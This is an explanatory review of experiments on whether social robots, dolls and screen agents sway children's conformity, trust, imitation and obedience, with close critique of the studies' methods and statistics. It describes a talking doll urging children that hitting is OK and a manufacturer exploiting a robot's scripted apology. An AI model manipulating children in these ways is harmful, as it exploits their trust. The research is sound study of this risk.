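# Are robots more persuasive to children than screen-based AI, and what restraint should follow?

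## What would show that a body makes a machine more persuasive?

A social robot is a machine with a physical body that interacts with people mainly through speech, gaze and gesture. Nurseries, museums and families already use these robots as tutors, guides and companions for children. Few of these jobs need a body the way vacuuming a floor does. A cartoon on a tablet could also teach French words, and the tablet would cost less. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) reviewed 65 experiments to examine when a robot is worth having if a simpler on-screen character could do the same work.

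The question also matters for children because they sometimes repeat a robot's mistakes, do what it suggests and tell it secrets. If the body causes this, robots and talking toys deserve special caution. But if a voice or a chat window has the same effect, rules aimed at robots would not cover most of the machines that children use.

### From text to a body in the room

The simplest of these machines is a text chatbot such as ChatGPT, which gives a child only words on a screen. A voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa adds a voice. (A smart speaker is a physical object, but it has no eyes or limbs, so a child has little to treat as a body.) A virtual agent is an animated character that can have a face and hands, but only on a screen. A telepresent robot is a real robot that the child sees only by video. An AI toy is a doll, plush animal or toy robot that converses through a language model,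 and it can sit in the child's lap. A co-present robot stands and moves in the same room as the child. In research, this robot is very often Nao, a small humanoid. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019) found Nao in 40 of the 86 studies it reviewed.

Embodiment here means having a physical body in the same room as the child, rather than being a picture, a voice or text. Some researchers use the word for any physical form, so they need a second term for being in the room. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) separates "physical embodiment" from "physical presence" because a telepresent robot has a body but is somewhere else. The steps from text to robot are also uneven, because bodies differ in which features they offer. A child can touch a plush bear with button eyes but gets no gaze from it, while a robot on a high table may look at the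 child but be out of reach. Since a body combines several features, an experiment may vary only some of them.

### What counts as influence

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separates two forms of conformity. In normative conformity, a person gives the group's answer to fit in, despite seeing that it is wrong. In informational conformity, the person is unsure and takes the others' answer as evidence. A child who doesn't know whether a whale is a fish, and says "fish" because everyone else did, shows the informational kind.

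A good experiment on the normative kind is Haun and Tomasello's *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children* (2011). It put four-year-olds in booths in groups of four, each with what seemed to be the same picture book. The children had to say whether the animal on one page was the daddy, the mommy or the baby of the family on the facing page, which they could do almost perfectly. But on 12 of 18 rounds the fourth child's book showed an animal of a different size, so that child heard three classmates in turn give a plainly wrong answer. Eighteen of 24 children went along at least once. In a second experiment, only 8 of 18 children went along when they could answer privately by pointing silently, according to Medical Xpress' *Peer pressure in preschool children* (2011). Haun and Tomasello concluded that the children had changed what they said in front of the others but kept their real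 judgment.

Obedience is doing what another tells or urges one to do, as when a robot tells a girl to put away a puzzle she hasn't finished and she does. Haun and Tomasello used other children as the majority partly to exclude obedience, since a child who yields to adults may simply fear punishment. A child who yields to a robot that an adult has introduced as a teacher may do so for the same reason.

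Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does, as when an AI toy gives a boy reasons to ask his parents for a second toy. The intention may belong only to the company that wrote the toy's instructions. If three robots only say wrong answers aloud, they are not persuading anyone, but a child may still change her answer. Experiments on conformity are therefore only indirect evidence about persuasion.

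Self-disclosure is telling another agent personal information, feelings or secrets, as when a boy tells a plush bear that he is afraid of someone in his class. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers measure it by counting words or pieces of information, or by noting whether the child gives away a secret. The paper treats self-disclosure as a sign of social trust, the belief that an agent means well and keeps its word.

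Competency trust is the belief that an agent is able and gives reliable information. In a common test, one agent names familiar things correctly and another calls a cup a ball. Both then give different names to an object that the child has never seen, and the child chooses whom to believe. The two kinds of trust can differ, so a child may happily tell one machine a secret but go to another for information. In *The Minds That Matter* (2025), children rated a "Mind" robot as intelligent and good to learn from, and a "Heart" robot as benevolent.

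### Two hypotheses

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University proposed that people treat computers socially without meaning to, an idea known as the "computers as social actors" hypothesis. They concluded that dealings with computers and other media are "fundamentally social and natural, just like interactions in real life" (quoted in Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018, *Children conform, adults resist*). Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to machines mindlessly, out of habit. This differs from anthropomorphism, which is attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to a machine. A student may be polite to a computer while knowing that it has no feelings to hurt.

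The hypothesis rests on an evolutionary argument. For almost all of human history, anything that praised or questioned a person was another person, so the brain had no occasion to develop a separate response to machines. This argument doesn't require the machine to have a body, and one early experiment used a computer that communicated only in text. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked twelve items by their value for survival in a desert, exchanged views with the computer about each item, and then ranked them again. The experimenters told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and these students moved their rankings significantly closer to the computer's. This shared stake made the on-screen text more influential, but calling the student and computer the "blue team" had no such effect.

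At least one result supporting the hypothesis has failed to replicate. In the original politeness experiment, which had ten students in each group, students rated a computer tutor higher when they typed the rating on that computer (5.6) than on an identical one next door (4.5). Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology while it is still new, though participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared data and been polite to both. Chatbots might still count as new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) relies on that expectation, and on the richer social cues that language models give. Reeves and Nass meant their claim to cover everyone, including children, but these experiments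 tested students. Age may matter a good deal, since in the experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, children yielded to a group of three robots, while adults resisted.

Wainer, Feil-Seifer and colleagues (2006), in *The role of physical embodiment in human-robot interaction*, tested the embodiment hypothesis that "physical embodiment has a measurable effect on performance and perception of social ...". This wording does not specify the direction of the effect or mention persuasion, although researchers usually take the hypothesis to mean that a body strengthens the social response. An older idea in philosophy has the same name, and Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, warn against confusing the two. The philosophical idea is that a person's own body shapes their thinking, whereas the robotics hypothesis is about how people react to the body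 of something else, so evidence for one does not support the other.

### Why a body might matter

Gaze is the most obvious way a body might make a machine more persuasive. *Honest machines?* (Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze, 2024) describes an experiment in which two-year-olds completed an action that a robot had left unfinished, but only if the robot had first made eye contact with them. A character on a flat screen can look out at its audience, but it has more trouble looking at a block beside a child's knee. Pointing is also harder from a screen, because it works best when both parties have the same objects in front of them.

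Touch may matter separately from embodiment. Van Straten and colleagues concluded from their review that physical interaction with a robot, rather than embodiment as such, seemed to make children feel closer to it. In the few studies that measured trust, embodiment made no difference.

A robot also shares the child's physical space. Deng and colleagues draw on Mutlu's argument that a virtual character invites people into its own world, as a story does, whereas a robot enters theirs and so seems to concern them directly. A robot at the table may also hold a child's attention longer because the child can't swipe it away.

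Experiments with human partners make it plausible that physical presence matters. In *Children conform the behavior of peers*, Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2014) taught two-year-olds one way to solve a problem and then let them watch other children use another. The two-year-olds switched much more often when those other children were still there. Deutsch and Gerard found something similar in adults. Students who sat face to face with a wrong majority made an average of 7.1 errors in its direction, compared with 5.9 for students behind partitions, who saw the others' supposed answers only as lights on a panel. When the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average rose to 12.5. A common goal therefore had a much larger effect than presence, much as in the desert experiment. Sitting face to face also changed two things at once, because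 students could see raised eyebrows and their answers were no longer anonymous. A voice assistant that knows which child is speaking also removes anonymity, even though it has no body.

A screen may even have the advantage. Older research often found a "video deficit", in which children learned less from a screen than from a live person. But Hoehl and colleagues point to newer work in which children sometimes gave more weight to a social rule when they saw it on a screen, perhaps because they have grown up with on-screen characters.

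### Three comparisons, one of which tests the body

Vollmer and colleagues compared children who answered questions beside robots with children who answered alone. If the children beside robots made more mistakes, this comparison can show that the robots' answers influenced them, but not that the robots' bodies did. Because the children who answered alone heard no wrong answers from anyone, the comparison can't rule out that three loudspeakers giving the robots' answers would have had the same effect.

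Comparing a robot with a human tests whether a machine can stand in for a person, not whether a body makes the machine more persuasive. This matters to schools considering robot tutors, or to an interviewer who hopes a child will say more to a robot. But a person and a robot both have bodies, and they differ in almost everything else, including voice, fluency, authority and the power to scold. If children trust the two equally, that doesn't show whether the robot's body helped.

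Only a comparison between a robot and the same agent on a screen isolates the effect of the body. Both groups of children have a partner that says the same things, so any difference in how much they are persuaded is due to the body, provided nothing else differed between the groups.

The choice of screen version also matters, because a cartoon may differ from the robot in looks as well as in presence. *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge and colleagues, 2011) avoided this by having people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. Adding a third group with a virtual agent would show whether it matters that the robot on screen is real. Li's survey, which mainly counted how many results favoured each version, favoured robots in the room over both robots on video and virtual agents, and found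 no difference between the two screen versions.

### What has to stay the same

The robot and the tablet must first have the same voice. If the robot had a warm recorded voice and the tablet a flat synthetic one, the study would be testing voices, and a better loudspeaker might cause the same problem. The script must also match, including the length of pauses and what the agent does when a child says nothing. The agents must have the same role too. Deng and colleagues place agents on a scale from subordinate through peer to superior, and children may obey a robot that the experimenter introduces as a teacher more readily than a tablet presented as a "game". Both groups need the same time with their partner, since ten extra minutes of chat could by themselves make a child more willing to confide.

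Novelty is harder to equalise. Most children have seen hundreds of cartoon characters and few robots, so in a single session the robot is also more exciting. Heyselaar cites studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. A fair test would let children get used to both machines first, or run for several weeks to check whether the difference lasts.

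Many of these experiments use a method called Wizard of Oz, in which a robot seems to act by itself but a hidden operator listens to the child and picks its next line. Van Straten and colleagues found that 53 of their 86 studies relied on the method wholly or in part. It lets a robot respond sensibly to whatever a child says, but the child may then be responding to a better conversationalist than any robot on sale. If the study compares a robot with a screen, the operator may also unintentionally give the robot quicker or kinder replies, because they know which machine is in use. Fixed rules for choosing each line reduce that risk.

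Finally, a study needs enough children to detect a difference. Researchers often express the difference between two groups' averages as an effect size, d, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ). If children follow an average of six of a robot's ten suggestions and five of a tablet's ten, with a standard deviation of two, then d is 0.5. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Heyselaar calculated that a study needs 128 people across two groups to reach that power for a d of 0.5.

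Smaller effects take far more children to detect. When Stower and colleagues pooled studies of whether children place more social trust in more human-like robots, or in human partners, the average effect was 0.18. Detecting an effect of that size would take 491 children in each group. The studies that compared separate groups had 34 children on average, which gave them about an 11% chance of detecting it. If a body adds a similarly small amount, an experiment with 34 children will usually miss it, so finding no difference between robot and tablet is very weak evidence that there is none. Small samples also make it more likely that a positive result is a fluke.

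## Do children conform to robots and obey them?

Much of the worry about robots swaying children comes from a study that Vollmer and colleagues ran in a single day at a primary school in Plymouth, England. Children aged seven to nine compared the lengths of lines, some at a table with three Nao robots and others without robots. The children who sat with the robots made more mistakes, and most of their wrong answers repeated what the robots had just said.

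### Three robots and an "eye test"

The task comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in 1951 asked male college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the group was working for Asch. Before the student's turn, they all named the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 rounds (the critical trials) and the right line on the other six (the neutral trials). The students went along with the group on 32% of the critical trials, although a quarter of them never did. In later versions, people tended to resist when they wrote their answers privately, and conformity dropped sharply when one other person in the group dissented.

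Vollmer and colleagues kept Asch's line lengths and order of rounds but replaced the accomplices with robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. When new lines appeared on a television, each robot turned to look, paused for about a second and named a line. Sometimes it then looked at the child for a second and a half, which the researchers added to create some pressure. The child always answered last, out loud. The experimenter used the robots' names, made eye contact with them and told each child that this was an "eye test".

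Twenty-two children sat with the robots, and 21 did the task with only the experimenter in the room. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*, the children without robots were right 87% of the time and those with robots 75%. On the critical trials, 74% of the robot group's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Each round offered two wrong lines, so about half of careless errors would have matched by chance.

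The neutral trials are evidence against the idea that three blinking robots simply distracted the children into misjudging the lines. The robots were just as odd and just as close on those six rounds, so distraction should have lowered the children's accuracy there too. It didn't, and if anything they did slightly better than the children without robots. These trials can't rule out that distracted children stopped checking the lines and repeated whatever the robots said, since those children would do well on neutral trials and badly on critical ones. But they would still be taking answers from the robots, which is the effect in question.

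### How many children gave in

Digital Trends' *Robots can peer pressure kids* reported that "74 percent of kids gave the same incorrect answer as the robots", but 74% is the share of wrong answers that matched the robots'. Children in the robot group got 75% of answers right. Neither figure is the share of children who gave in, and Vollmer and colleagues don't report how many did so even once. Their statistics imply about 65 wrong answers on 264 critical trials, and that 48 of those answers matched the robots'. That total could come from four children who followed the robots every time or from 22 children who each followed them about twice.

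On average, children made between one and two more mistakes in twelve rounds when they sat with the robots than when they worked alone. Vollmer and colleagues also gave the task to 60 adults: 20 worked alone, 20 sat with three human accomplices and 20 sat with the three robots. The adults beside people gave the accomplices' wrong answer on roughly 29 of 240 critical trials, or 12%, compared with 18% for the children beside robots, calculated the same way. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the children made more mistakes even when alone. The adults beside robots did no worse than the adults who worked alone.

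Digital Trends also concluded that most children treat pressure from robots like pressure from other children. The experiment can't support this because it didn't test any child alongside other children. Vollmer and colleagues left out that condition because it is hard to get several children to pose convincingly as fellow participants, and they list the omission as a limitation. The experiment had no screen condition either.

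The sample was also small. The researchers calculated that the study had a 71% chance of detecting an effect as large as d = 0.8, so it could have missed smaller effects. Studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they do find.

The robots' authority may also have come from the adult who brought them into the school and treated them as colleagues. Vollmer and colleagues accept this but argue that the pressure is still real, because every robot belongs to a person or organisation whose influence it may pass on. That is a good reply if the concern is companies that sell robots to families. But it doesn't support the claim that a physical body makes robots more persuasive, because an adult could lend the same authority to a tablet.

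### Fitting in or taking advice

The Plymouth children may have gone along with the robots to fit in (normative conformity), because they took the robots' answers as advice (informational conformity), or for both reasons. Vollmer and colleagues interpret their result as normative conformity because they consider the right line plain to see. But the children got about one answer in eight wrong even without robots, whereas the four-year-olds in Haun and Tomasello's picture-book experiment could do their task almost perfectly. A seven-year-old who is unsure about a line and hears three robots agree has a sensible reason to go with them. Private answers, which Haun and Tomasello collected and Vollmer and colleagues did not, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

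The contrast with adults is also less clear than the paper's title, *Children conform, adults resist*, suggests. The adults, but not the children, had read an information sheet that described the research as a study of how well humans and robots tell lines apart. This may have led adults to take a robot's wrong answer as a sign of poor eyesight.

Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) found, like Vollmer, that adults conformed to people but not to a group of Naos. Other experiments, several of them described in *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023), have found that adults do follow robots. Salomons and colleagues (2018) used a picture game with no right answer, and adults moved towards the choices of three small robots until the robots lost their credibility. Elson and colleagues (2022) put 119 people aged 19 to 24 in a simulated video call with seven Naos, and just under half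 of the participants conformed. Qin and colleagues (2022) found some conformity in adults with only one Nao present. Adults seem to resist robots mainly when they can see for themselves that the robots are wrong, and even then not reliably, so the Plymouth children may differ from adults mainly in how readily they conform.

### Whom children believe about new words

If children are partly taking a robot's advice, it matters whether they regard the robot as a good source. Researchers usually study this with the naming test for competency trust. In *Young children treat robots as informants* (Breazeal, Harris and colleagues, 2016), children aged three to five met two robots that talked about unfamiliar animals. The children asked the robots for information and remembered what they heard. Because both informants were robots, the study can't show how a robot compares with a person.

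Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, compared children's trust in a robot and in a human adult, testing 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Each child saw either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same speaker name new ones. Children accepted new words from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate adult. When the speaker had made mistakes, the older children distrusted both the robot and the adult, while the younger ones trusted the robot less than the adult.

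A larger experiment tested how children respond when a reliable source starts making mistakes. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven play a word-guessing game over Zoom with a partner on video, either a Nao robot or a young woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner picked one of three names for a strange object, then the child picked. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each error, the partner admitted the mistake, admitted it and apologised, or pointed at the child and said "haha I told you the wrong one".

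In the first round, before the children knew anything about their partner, 62% of them followed the robot and 61% the woman. Random guessing would have given 33%. After one wrong answer, between 57% and 68% of the children in the various groups still followed their partner, but by the last round this had fallen to 25% or less. Overall, the children trusted the robot and the woman at similar rates, both before and after their partner began making mistakes, though the study could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger differences. The one clear exception was that the older children kept trusting an apologetic robot for longer than an apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children of six or seven hear a person's apology as routine politeness but don't expect one from a machine, and so take the robot's as sincere. A manufacturer could easily exploit this by adding a recorded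 apology, which wouldn't make the robot's next answer any more accurate.

When children have to choose between a robot and a person, they sometimes prefer the robot. Stower, Kappas and Sommer, in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), showed 111 children aged three to six videos of both. When only one had named familiar objects correctly, the children preferred that one's word for a new object. When both had, they leaned towards the robot's. They also tended to prefer the robot socially, and they judged that an unreliable person, but not an unreliable robot, did things on purpose. In *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, Dolan (2024) points out that the children may simply have been excited by a new kind of machine.

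That explanation fits the difference in design. A child who finds the robot only slightly more interesting may pick it every time when choosing between the two, yet accept the same number of words from either partner when meeting only one. So a preference for the robot in a forced choice doesn't necessarily mean that a robot on its own would persuade more.

Researchers at Concordia University tested a different choice, between a competent robot and an incompetent human. As The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* describes, children watched a video of a young woman sitting beside a Nao robot with familiar objects between them. Three-year-olds showed no preference, but five-year-olds were much more likely to choose the robot. According to Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, the results were similar with a truck-shaped robot,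 so five-year-olds seem to prefer learning from an accurate robot over an inaccurate person even when the robot doesn't look human.

The ages at which children favour the robot differ across these studies, but a recurring finding is that older preschoolers trust a speaker of either kind less after it has made mistakes. That is reassuring when children can spot the mistakes, as when a robot calls a car a book, but less so when a chatbot is right about everything a child can check and wrong about something she can't.

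Flanagan; Stower, Kappas and Sommer; and the Concordia team all showed the robot on video, so its physical presence can't explain why the children believed it about as readily as they believed a person, or more readily.

### Copying pointless actions

Children can easily accept a word because they lose nothing if it is wrong. Imitation experiments can test whether they will also waste effort. From about preschool age, children copy steps that plainly do nothing, such as tapping the lid of a box before opening it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. One explanation is that children think the extra steps must do something. Another is that they copy for social reasons, because they want to be like the person showing them or believe that this is how it is done.

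*Preschoolers’ Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots* (Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues, 2020) compared how 107 children aged five or six copied unnecessary actions by a robot or a human. A see-through box held golden marbles that children could swap for stickers, and a lever and a button on the box visibly did nothing. On video, either a Nao robot or a woman moved the lever, pressed the button and took out a marble, then took one out directly, and then repeated the full sequence. After each video, the experimenter told the child to get a marble any way they liked and left the room.

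The researchers counted how many of the two useless actions each child performed. Children who saw no video averaged 0.39. Those who watched the woman averaged 1.45, 0.52 and 1.48 over the three rounds, and those who watched the robot averaged 1.53, 0.65 and 1.62. The small differences between robot and woman were well within chance. The third round is the most informative because the children had by then taken a marble out the quick way themselves. They could hardly believe that the lever mattered, yet they went back to using it.

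This looks like a social motive, and a robot triggered it as well as a person did. The robot also had this effect in private, whereas children in the classroom experiments answered in front of the group. But the experimenter had chosen the video and asked each child to watch it carefully, so some children may have been following her wishes. The woman in the video also copied the robot's stiff movements to keep the two demonstrations alike, which may have made their effects on the children more similar.

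Flanagan and colleagues, however, cite a 2020 study by Sommer and colleagues in which children imitated robots, but less than they imitated people. Schleihauf and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which children copied useless actions from a puppet, but also less than from a person. They attribute this to the children being able to see someone working the puppet, whereas a robot appears to act by itself.

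*Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children* by Araguas, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) describes a French experiment in which 62 children aged three to six learned in person from either a Nao robot or a human. They named and pointed to parts of the body, repeated sequences such as touching the eye and then the belly, and recognised emotions from postures. The researchers expected the children to do better with the human, but found no difference in most tasks. In the sequence task, children's scores rose more steeply with age when the human demonstrated. The human was at some disadvantage, however, because she wore a face mask due to COVID-19, gave no encouragement and stayed as neutral as she could, which made her less engaging than teachers usually are.

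### A doll that approves of hitting

None of the experiments so far asked children to go against something they cared about. *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) came closer, and it tested conformity and obedience in the same children. It used My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll that looks and sounds like a toddler but can't move or see. A researcher secretly chose the doll's lines on a phone. Of 40 children aged four to ten, 12 had the doll as a partner, 14 had an adult and 14 had no partner.

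The children first watched five short videos on a tablet and said whether the behaviour in each was "OK" or "not OK". Two of the questions were moral (teasing and hitting another child) and three were about conventions, such as wearing a costume to daycare or taking out a toy at snack time. The children who had a partner then played tic-tac-toe with it. The adult had instructions to be silly and lose at least half the games. Then the children answered the five questions again, but this time the partner said before each answer that the behaviour was OK, and didn't argue if the child disagreed.

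The researchers counted how often a child switched from "not OK" to "OK". Children paired with the adult switched significantly more often than children without a partner, but the difference was clear only for conventions. Earlier research on peer pressure found the same tendency, presumably because rules about costumes are more arbitrary than rules about hitting. The doll's effect was weaker overall and, oddly, statistically significant on the moral questions but not on the conventional ones.

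Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that children were testing the doll. A child they call Jamie heard the doll approve of teasing, stared at it, and answered "not OK". At the next question Jamie looked at the doll again and said "OK", then did the same twice more. In an earlier study the researchers cite, people broke social norms more readily beside a robot, because it wouldn't judge them and they were curious about its reaction. If Jamie was testing the doll in this way, the new answers don't show a change in moral judgement. The other explanation is that children thought the doll didn't know the rules, so they ignored what it said about conventions.

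Each explanation accounts for only half of the result. Children who wanted to see what the doll would do could have played along on the questions about costumes and snack time too. Children who thought the doll didn't know the rules had even less reason to believe it about hitting. Asking the five questions again after the doll had left would have helped show whether children were playing along, since a child who was only playing would probably have gone back to "not OK".

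The doll's apparent influence may also be due to chance. The researchers compared the partners with the no-partner group six times, and each extra comparison makes a "significant" result more likely to appear by chance alone. The doll's p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the partner had no effect, were 0.048 overall and 0.033 on moral questions, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A common correction for six comparisons would lower the limit to about 0.008, and only the adult's overall effect (0.004) would pass. The median child with the doll changed no moral answers. The researchers also didn't report a direct test of the doll against the adult on the moral questions, so the apparent reversal rests on the doll's result falling just inside the limit and the adult's falling outside it. The safest reading is that a talking doll may shift some children's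 stated moral judgements, which is worrying enough to justify a larger study.

### The forbidden box

After the questions, 31 of the children took a test of obedience. The researcher gave each child a box containing a treat, asked the child not to look inside and went to fetch a parent. Eleven children waited without a partner, 12 with the adult and 8 with the doll. Once a minute, the partner encouraged the child to look. The first prompt was a remark that there was a surprise in the box, and the fifth and last was "Look inside the box and let's see the treat." The wait ended after five minutes, or earlier if the child opened the box or called the researcher back.

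The full wait was five minutes. Children without a partner waited 4 minutes 53 seconds on average, those with the adult 3 minutes 51 seconds, and the eight with the doll 4 minutes 58 seconds. Eight children opened the box, six of whom were with the adult.

Most of the children rejected the doll's suggestions throughout. One boy, Casey, told the doll that it was being very naughty, moved the box out of its reach and explained that they had to wait. Children also refused the adult's suggestions at first, but by the end almost half of them admitted that they wanted to look, compared with only one child with the doll. Williams and colleagues attribute the adult's success to rapport, and suggest that some children treated the doll as a younger child who needed to learn how to behave.

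The second idea fits what Casey said, and it limits what we can conclude about machines from the experiment. The doll sounded like a toddler and the human was an adult, so they differed in apparent age as well as in being alive. A real two-year-old might have had no more success than the doll. Williams and colleagues had wanted a child as the human partner, but decided that training one to mislead other children would be unethical. They expect that a toy with an adult's voice would have more influence, but they didn't test one. The doll's instruction was also hard to follow, because obeying it meant defying the researcher who had just asked the child to wait.

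Eight children are too few to show that a talking doll can't persuade a child to open the box. If one child in five would open it for the doll, about 17% of groups of eight would include no such child. The researchers report no significance test for the waiting times. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that children will do whatever a talking toy proposes, since the doll tried five times with each child and the children mostly scolded it.

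Children's ratings of the doll's intelligence, truthfulness and likeness to a person did not correlate with how often they conformed. A boy called Avery rejected every one of the doll's answers, often telling it off, but afterwards said that it always told the truth because "She is a very nice doll."

### The rest of the evidence on obedience

Children do follow a robot's instructions when they have no reason to refuse. In *Children Comply with a Robot's Indirect Requests*, Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2014) had 28 children aged seven and eight sort pictures of aliens on a large touchscreen while a robot acted as teacher. The robot would move an alien to the middle of the screen and ask something like "How about this one with green arms?" On average, a child sorted the suggested alien straight away 11.3 times, and later or not at all 1.1 times. Children complied no less often with an on-screen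 version of the robot.

Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that the children could only sort aliens, so all they could choose was which one to take next. The robot had also just put its suggestion in the most convenient place. Better evidence comes from the times the robot interrupted a child who was already moving another picture. Children usually still dropped their own plan and took the robot's alien (2.4 times on average, against 1.0 when they didn't). This shows that children will let a robot teacher redirect them in a harmless task, but not that they would obey a request they had reason to refuse.

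One experiment tested whether a robot's mistakes make children less willing to do as it asks. In *What? That's Not a Chair!*, Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues had 17 children aged three to five listen to two Nao robots, one of which gave familiar objects the wrong names. When both robots later used the same made-up word for different objects, the children sided with the accurate robot 71% of the time. At tidy-up time, one robot asked them to put the basket of toys on a red sheet of paper and the other asked them to put it on a white one. The children split almost evenly the first time, but the second time 13 of the 17 chose the spot named by the inaccurate robot.

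The researchers report no significant preference either time, although a split of 13 to 4 is at the edge of what chance would explain. If the preference is real, it favors the faulty robot. Perhaps the children had lost track of which robot was which, since the two looked and sounded the same. Or perhaps they saw no connection between knowing words and deciding where a basket goes, in which case a child might stop believing a faulty robot and still do what it asks. The test can't show whether either explanation is right. It also can't measure obedience itself, because the experimenter asked every child to choose one of the two spots and then put the basket there herself.

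No experiment since 2024 appears to have tested whether children obey a robot that urges them to break a rule, and the experiments above leave out voice assistants. The nearest recent work is *Can You Help Me?* by Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which a robot asks children for help. But that paper is about how children come to feel connected to a robot, and helping a robot that asks is kindness rather than obedience. The evidence that children resist a machine's urging therefore comes mostly from eight children and one doll, while the evidence that they comply comes from a task in which children sorted aliens.

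Studies of adults can't fill this gap, but they show that compliance depends heavily on the request. Geiskkovitch and colleagues mention an experiment in which adults said they trusted a faulty robot less than a working one, then poured orange juice into a plant because the robot asked them to. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes another in which adults doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more when a robot was in charge than when a person was. The same paper cites one study in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the experimenter, and another in which they complied more with a robot that had no authority. It also cites evidence that people may not accept a robot's right to punish them. A child used to obeying adults may see a robot's authority differently, particularly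 if her teacher has told her to listen to it.

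## Does the same agent influence children more as a robot than on a screen?

Li's survey of 33 experiments provides the broadest support for the idea that a body makes a machine more persuasive. Robots in the room persuaded people more than robots shown on a screen or virtual agents did, and people also judged them more favourably. Li credits the robot's presence in the room rather than its physical form. The survey's conclusions don't separate children from adults.

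Li counted results, so an experiment with 20 people counts as much as one with 200, and a small difference as much as a large one. The count can show which way the results lean, but not how much more persuasive a body makes an agent. It may also exaggerate the lean, because studies that find a difference are easier to publish than studies that don't.

Few of the experiments were clean tests, either. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, point out that only four of the studies in Li's survey compared people's impressions of a humanoid robot in the room with those of one on video. Few of the comparisons with animated characters kept everything else the same. Mara and colleagues count six publications in the later review by Deng and colleagues that compared a live robot with a video of the same robot. The results were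 mixed, and the robot on video did better in two experiments.

Answering this question requires experiments with children, but most of these have recorded how long children looked, talked or played, how much they liked the agent, or how much they learned. None of these can substitute for a measure of persuasion, because a child can enjoy a robot's company and still ignore its advice.

### Attention and talk

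A hospital trial in Boston comes close to the ideal comparison. In *Huggable* (2017), Jeong, Breazeal and colleagues gave 54 patients aged three to ten one of three teddy bears: a robot, an animated bear on a tablet, or an ordinary plush toy. The robot and the tablet bear could make the same movements. A child life specialist (a hospital worker who helps children cope with treatment through play) sat outside the room and spoke through the robot or the tablet bear in a raised, childlike voice. A second specialist stayed at the bedside and worked the plush bear like a puppet. The children could play for as long as they liked.

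Children spent the most time with the robot and talked the most when they had it, followed by the tablet bear and then the plush bear. Their families also joined in more when the robot was there. The plush bear had a body but no responsive character, so a body alone did little to keep children talking.

The evidence that the robot outperformed the tablet is weaker than the evidence that it outperformed the plush bear. For their main test, Jeong and colleagues coded the three groups as −1, 0 and 1 and fitted a line through the results. When the groups are about equal in size, the slope of that line depends mainly on the difference between the robot and the plush bear, and the tablet group, coded 0, hardly affects it. A second test showed that the three groups differed, but not which groups differed from each other. The researchers report no direct test of the robot against the tablet for time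 or talk.

The researchers also rated how much the children moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.07 at the start of the session to 0.24 at the end for children with the robot, but changed little for those with the tablet (0.15 to 0.19) or the plush bear (0.17 to 0.18). However, the robot group started at about half the level of the others, perhaps because the children needed time to get used to a strange machine. By the end, their lead over the tablet group was small compared with the differences between individual children. The three specialists who took part told the researchers they saw no critical difference between the robot and the tablet in how well each engaged children.

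In a second *Huggable* paper, Jeong and colleagues (2018) report that children with the tablet bear tended to focus on it more exclusively and respond less to other people, whereas the robot drew others into the conversation. The more engaging machine is therefore not necessarily the riskier one. A child may spend less time with a tablet bear but give it more of her undivided attention. A robot that keeps her talking for longer has more chances to influence her, but a parent who has joined in can also contradict it.

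Gaze gives a more direct comparison. Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme's *Comparing Robot Embodiments in a Guided Discovery Learning Interaction with Children* (2015) reports more fully on the alien-sorting experiment, in which 15 children met a real Nao and 13 met an animated one of about the same size on a monitor. Children looked at the real robot for 9.4 seconds per minute and at the animated one for 7.5, a statistically significant difference. They looked at the real robot more even though the animated one seemed to look at them more. A flat picture that faces forward appears to be looking at whoever is in front of it.

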